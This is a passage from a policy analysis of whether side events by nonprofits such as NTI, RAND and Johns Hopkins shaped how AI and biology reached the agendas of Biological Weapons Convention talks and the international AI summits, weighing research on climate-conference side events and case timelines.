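Delegates who wanted "technology-agnostic" text in August 2025 expected it to become part of a Review Conference decision and worried that a list of today's technologies would soon look dated. Guthrie noted that many analysts credit the Convention's long reach to the same approach. The treaty bans biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, however they are made. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) also describes this focus on intent as resilient and adaptable to technological change, although NTI has campaigned for more attention to AI.

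The Convention's ban does not list specific techniques, so a virus designed with AI for use as a weapon is already illegal without any amendment. If the treaty had listed the techniques of 1972, a government could have argued that gene editing was allowed.

But the argument is much weaker for a work programme, because a committee that spends its first year on AI does not make any other technology legal and can move to another subject the next year. The treaty's history therefore supports general wording for the mechanism's permanent functions but is little help in deciding what should be on its first agenda.

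Nelson wrote that "AI model updates happen in weeks, while our diplomatic cycles take years." She wanted States Parties to set up the mechanism and make AI and the life sciences its first broad theme in the same decision, so that experts would not have to wait another year to learn what to study.

The Convention's record is weak evidence that subjects get no work unless they are named. No standing body has studied AI in the four years since paragraph 19, but the general wording cannot be the main cause, because no such body exists yet. The consensus rules are a better reason to think Nelson is right. Adding AI later would require every government's agreement again, at a meeting where its supporters may have less to offer in return, whereas a government that objects to including AI in the founding decision has to hold up the whole package.

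Naming something in a draft can also draw objections to it. The October draft named and welcomed the Tianjin guidelines on codes of conduct for scientists. The United States had supported endorsing them in 2022, but in August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence. Iran wanted only to "take note" of them, while China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Delegations spent time on the choice of verb even though the guidelines are voluntary and had wide support. AI is a subject of open rivalry between the United States and China, so a sentence about it could easily lead to a similar dispute.

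Nelson also wanted the paragraph on codes of conduct to mention people who work in AI and computational biology. The October draft refers only to "relevant national professionals", which could include them. The general wording is a problem here because a software engineer is unlikely to read a treaty on biological weapons and conclude that the phrase applies to them. Since the codes are voluntary, naming these workers would also put little burden on governments.

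These additions would have been easier to make in 2025. By August 2026 most of the text was green, and Meyer told delegations that he would not change green text. But in the October draft, the choice of a first theme is a separate decision for the Review Conference. If that arrangement survives, governments could choose AI in 2027 without reopening the wording of the mechanism, though they would still need consensus.

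## Did the side events cause what reached the official agendas?

Nobody has shown that a side event put AI and biology on an official agenda. In two of the four best-documented cases, the official text came before the event. Research on other negotiations suggests that side events can teach delegates a lot and occasionally introduce a new subject, but that most governments have settled their positions before the events take place.

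### Research on UN climate conferences

Most of the research is about the yearly UN climate conferences. *Functions of COP side-events in climate-change governance* (Hjerpe and Linnér, 2010) draws on two surveys of more than 2,000 people who organised or attended side events at the 2007 and 2008 conferences. All groups found the events useful for their work, particularly participants from Africa and less-developed countries. The study also reports that, historically, new items came up at side events before delegates discussed them in the formal talks.

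That last finding, the most encouraging for organisers, doesn't show that side events caused what reached the official agendas. People who follow a negotiation closely often know what governments are planning to raise, and may hold an event on it first. The survey respondents had also chosen to run or attend side events, so they were likely to think well of such events.

Schroeder and Lovell (2012), in *The role of non-nation-state actors and side events*, found that between 60 and 75 per cent of official side events at then-recent climate conferences related directly to items under negotiation. This could mean that side events influence the talks, or that organisers pick their topics from the agenda, as NTI and Johns Hopkins seem to have done in Geneva in December 2024. Schroeder and Lovell thought the events were good for exchanging ideas and meeting people, but too weak a format to coordinate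 outside groups' work with the official process.

In *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (2011), Katharina Rietig studied academics who tried to influence the climate talks around the 2009 Copenhagen conference. The evidence included observation of 84 meetings and interviews with 21 government delegates. Academics who mainly watched the talks and visited side events had negligible influence. Those who advised delegations, sometimes by speaking at side events, had more influence. The most influential joined a government's delegation and could work on the negotiating text.

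Academics had the most influence before a government had formed its position, and their influence declined as the conference approached. An Irish delegate said that advice was most useful straight after the previous conference, because once the EU had agreed on a position there was "a very small margin to maneuver". The study may overstate academics' influence in general, because Rietig attended as a representative of the research organisations and much of the evidence is what delegates and academics said about academics. The finding on timing is more convincing because delegates from several rival negotiating blocs agreed on it.

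Newer research has broadened the study of side events but has not settled whether they influence official talks. Taillandier, Groen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the formal spotlight*, reviewed 30 articles and found 26 functions that side events can have, but most of the articles were about climate conferences. The same team observed side events at four sessions of the plastics treaty talks between November 2023 and August 2025. Its conference paper, *Functions of side events in environmental negotiations*, concludes that the events "may influence" both the outcome of talks and what participants do elsewhere. Event programmes and treaty drafts are unlikely to provide a firm answer when even direct observation led to such a tentative conclusion.

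### Why campaigners take up some weapons issues

Disarmament researchers have studied how NGOs choose their issues more than they have studied side events. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) asked why campaigners had taken up landmines and blinding lasers but largely left depleted uranium and autonomous weapons alone. Carpenter concluded that a few well-connected organisations decide what the rest of the network works on. An issue can have committed advocates for years but make no progress until one of those organisations adopts it.

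Autonomous weapons soon became an example of this. A small group of specialists had been warning about them since 2004, but other campaigners had virtually ignored its calls for a ban, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. That changed after Human Rights Watch published on the subject in 2012, and a coalition launched a campaign in April 2013.

In a later study, *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), researchers held focus groups with people who worked on human security. Participants mentioned many reasons for choosing an issue, including the political climate and the reputation of whoever was promoting it. But when they assessed particular issues, they most consistently cited the nature of the issue and relations between organisations in the network.

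AI and biology passed this stage early. NTI and Johns Hopkins are about as well connected as any NGOs in the field, and NTI had published a full report on the subject by October 2023. Carpenter's argument helps explain why AI spread so quickly across side-event programmes, but it does less to explain why governments have done so little with it, because governments did not choose the topics.

### How far the climate findings apply

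Biological Weapons Convention meetings are much smaller than climate conferences. More than 30,000 people went to the Copenhagen climate conference, about 20,000 of them from civil society. The number of NGOs registered at the Convention grew from three in 1980 to just over 30 in 2016, according to Yong-Bee Lim, Kathleen Vogel and David Gillum in Issues in Science and Technology's *Preparing for Twenty-First-Century Bioweapons* (2022). A speaker in Geneva can realistically hope to meet a good share of the influential delegates, which would be impossible at a climate conference.

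The NGOs also differ. Guthrie wrote in CBW Events (2007) that those at the Convention were mainly research groups, not campaigners. Rietig's academics are therefore a better comparison than the environmental groups that organise marches. But there is little direct evidence for testing this comparison, because scholars have not studied NGOs' role in this treaty extensively, as Van Willigen notes in *NGO's in the Biological Weapons Convention*, whereas they have done so for the cluster munitions treaty.

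The finding that side events help poorer countries probably applies more strongly to Convention meetings in Geneva than to climate talks. Convention delegates have no equivalent of the large international scientific panel that climate delegates can turn to for advice, and many come from missions where one or two people cover several treaties.

The finding on timing also applies here, since a lunchtime event in the middle of a session comes too late to change most delegations' instructions for that session. But the Working Group has met repeatedly since 2023, so an event in August could still affect what a government says in December. Organisers thinking about the 2027 Review Conference may be early enough now.

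The Biological Weapons Convention's Working Group decides by consensus, which limits what side events can achieve there. The recent objections have come mainly from Russia and Iran. Briefing 50 sympathetic delegations does little to change either country's position, and most of the organisers are Western groups with few contacts in Moscow or Tehran. At the AI summits, the host draws up the agenda, so an organisation would do better to talk to the host's officials six months ahead than to hold a panel in the week of the summit.

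### Four questions about influence

Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, define NGOs as having influence when they deliberately pass on information and negotiators behave differently as a result. Simply being present is not enough. The definition guards against the common mistake of assuming that governments did something because an NGO asked for it. Governments may have had several other reasons, any of which would have been sufficient.

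Four questions follow from this for any side event:

- Did it take place before the official text?
- Did its wording, or an idea distinctive to it, appear in the text later?
- Has an official credited it?
- Would the text probably have been the same without it?

Officials seldom credit anyone in a diplomatic text, so the lack of a credit is only weak evidence that a side event had no influence. Dates are much stronger evidence, because an event cannot have put a topic on an agenda that already included it.

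| Case | Event came first? | Same idea in the text later? | Official credit? | Same result without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI's London launch and the Bletchley agenda | No | Biology was already on the agenda | None known for the launch | Yes |
| Paris workshop and the Seoul pledge on thresholds | No | The idea was in the pledge first | None known | Yes |
| Two Paris events and the Paris statement | Barely | No | None known | Yes |
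| Trial advisory body and the chair's 2024 proposal | Yes | Yes, but the idea was older | Support from a Friend of the Chair, but no credit | Probably |

### Bletchley

On 25 September 2023, five weeks before NTI's launch at the AI Fringe, the UK government named biological attacks in its introduction to the summit. The launch therefore did not put the subject on the agenda.

NTI's research may have had a small influence through the government's discussion paper, which also came out before the launch. But the research could at most have added detail to a concern the government had already made public.

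### The Seoul pledge and the Paris workshop

Here the nonprofits seem to have taken the idea from officials. Ministers in Seoul pledged to work on thresholds, with help from civil society, almost nine months before NTI and RAND held their workshop. NTI also referred to the Seoul Declaration's call to expand the network of AI safety institutes in its account of the workshop.

Officials also held their own events on thresholds. On 7 February 2025, four days before the workshop, the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute ran a two-hour session on the subject outside Paris, according to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*. Like the workshop, it was an official side event of the summit. If governments eventually agree on a threshold for biological risk, it is at least as likely to come from the institute, which tests the models, as from a workshop of 25 people.

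Ministers had asked for outside help with a difficult technical problem, and NTI and RAND provided some through the workshop. Because the workshop responded to a government agenda, it could at most have affected how governments carried out their pledge. Governments have not adopted any thresholds, so there is no result yet to credit to anyone.

### The Paris statement

NTI and RAND wanted to define unacceptable biological risk, and Johns Hopkins and Pour Demain wanted to set priorities for safety and security in the life sciences. The summit statement does not mention biology. Both pairs of organizations held their events on the last day of the summit, when governments normally have little left to do on a statement except sign it.

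The same thing happened a year later. Officials were circulating a nearly final version of the New Delhi declaration eight days before the closed-door panel on biosecurity, so the panel had almost no chance of changing it.

The Paris Peace Forum, a French nonprofit, worked with the host's priorities and offered France something it already wanted. Paris Peace Forum (2025) describes a summit about inequality, misinformation and the digital divide, and reports that the forum brought 50 "AI for good" projects to the Grand Palais, the main venue. The biosecurity groups had a much harder task, because they were working from a university lecture room and seeking attention for a danger that the host had not made a priority.

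### The trial advisory body

The academies' trial is the most likely case of influence. It took place in February 2024, more than nine months before the Working Group's chair, Frederico Meyer, proposed setting up a science mechanism. Some participants were close to the negotiations, and the mechanism in the later draft report has the same two parts that the academies tested.

But the design existed before the academies proposed it. At their side event in Geneva, María Garzón Maceda described an earlier UNIDIR publication that had set out governments' views and several options, including the hybrid, according to the InterAcademy Partnership. States Parties had also decided in 2022 to work towards a mechanism, and would very likely have had a similar proposal before them in December 2024 even without the meeting in Trieste.

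The side event can't have prompted the proposal, because it took place on 11 December, three days after Meyer circulated his text. It might have helped win support, but Russia's objection was about the group's mandate, which scientific evidence could not have answered.

The trial may still have made the idea easier to accept by giving delegates a working example. The support of a Friend of the Chair shows that someone inside the talks thought an advisory body was worthwhile. Interviews with delegates could show whether the trial changed anyone's mind, but nobody seems to have published any. The trial used AI as a sample topic, but that choice has not carried over into the known wording of the drafts.

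### An outside idea that did leave a trace

The Tianjin guidelines on codes of conduct for scientists, which came from universities and science academies, are a useful comparison. The October 2025 draft welcomed them by name, which is good evidence of influence because the name could hardly have got there any other way.

Outside work can influence this treaty's documents, so the absence of any trace of the AI events is slightly stronger evidence that they had no effect. However, Lim and colleagues link the guidelines to unofficial dialogues between experts and current or former officials, not to side events. The guidelines date from 2021 and took four years to reach the draft. INHR's recommendations on AI came out only in December 2025, so it is too early to expect the same of them.

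### Other explanations

The concern at Bletchley most likely came from governments' own advisers. In a speech in late October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak cited warnings from British intelligence about AI, including its possible use in chemical and biological weapons. Intelligence agencies brief the prime minister directly, so they didn't need side events to reach him.

AI companies are a better explanation for the thresholds than the side events are. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas, and seven companies did so. One area was how they would add safeguards as their models became more capable. At the summit, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's policy for doing this. Six months later, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds. The companies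 also had an interest in this approach because it lets them choose the thresholds.

Direct lobbying is harder to trace, but the nonprofits do it. In early 2025, for instance, NTI answered a US government request for ideas on its AI Action Plan. If someone makes an argument to an official in private and repeats it at a side event a month later, anyone looking only at the public record would credit the event. So evidence that NTI or RAND had influenced a government would not be enough to show that side events work.

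In Geneva, delegates were citing AI before any of the known side events, and the United States used side events to promote a verification plan that its president had already announced. Governments, at least, often use side events to publicise existing policies.

### The case for side events

Organisers can reply that side events influence delegates in ways treaty text doesn't show. David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix of NTI argue that explaining science in terms delegations can use "is what turns a technical debate into a negotiable one". They also see a role for NGOs in making practical tools, for example to help countries file reports or carry out their obligations at home. A delegate who learns at lunch what a protein design tool does may ask a better question that afternoon without any document recording the connection.

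Lim and colleagues argue more broadly that NGOs can build trust between governments that distrust each other, try out ideas that no government wants to propose yet, and bring in people who are rarely heard at Convention meetings, such as amateur biologists and biotechnology companies. They also quote Guthrie's point that NGOs go to these meetings partly to learn from governments, and take what they learn into other debates.

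There are signs of this kind of learning. Cassidy Nelson's suggestion to count access to AI models as assistance under Article X reflects an understanding of what many developing countries want from the treaty. NTI's 2023 recommendations contain nothing like it.

The climate surveys support the claim that delegates find side events useful. But when a benefit leaves no record, organisers can claim it whatever happens in the talks. Stiefel and Essix themselves report that the Working Group made measurable progress in August 2026 when delegations moved into small consultation groups, which NGOs cannot join.

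### The case against

One criticism is that side events mostly bring together people who already agree. Schroeder and Lovell interviewed people who attended climate conferences and found, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Crashing the Party*, that many cared about the negotiations mainly because they brought everyone else to the same city. A Latin American delegate complained to Rietig that some observers were "taking up meeting space" and contributed nothing constructive.

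The AI events are open to this criticism. INHR lists 15 endorsers in one copy of its recommendations to governments, and at least five of them, including INHR itself, have organised or co-organised side events on AI and biology. Their endorsement of one another's work is weak evidence that anyone outside the circle is persuaded. The criticism is fairer for the summits than for Geneva, where Iranian and Pakistani representatives attended the academies' session and asked questions.

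Hjerpe and Linnér also warned that side events could favour NGOs from industrialised countries unless organisers brought in a wider range of people. Lim and colleagues describe the same problem at the Convention, where relatively few NGOs take part and many come from a small number of Western countries. They blame cost, language barriers and the fact that many groups have never heard of the treaty. A panel from Washington, Baltimore and London will not reassure a delegate who suspects that talk of AI risk is an excuse for rich countries to impose new export controls.

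The other main criticism is that AI draws attention from older problems. Some of the experts in Trieste feared it would draw attention from familiar pathogens. The treaty also has unresolved problems. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint on international cooperation, points out that after 50 years each country still decides for itself what Article X requires and whether it has complied. Lim and colleagues were more worried about disinformation, after Russia used the treaty's consultation procedure in 2022 to pursue debunked claims about American laboratories in Ukraine.

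So far there is little sign that AI has drawn attention away from these problems. Delegations have spent most of their recent sessions on such old disputes and have hardly discussed AI. The competition for time mainly affects small delegations and the NGOs themselves. A diplomat who attends a lunchtime briefing on AI cannot use that hour to negotiate over Article X, and a biosecurity group with a small staff has to choose which of the two topics to cover at its next event.
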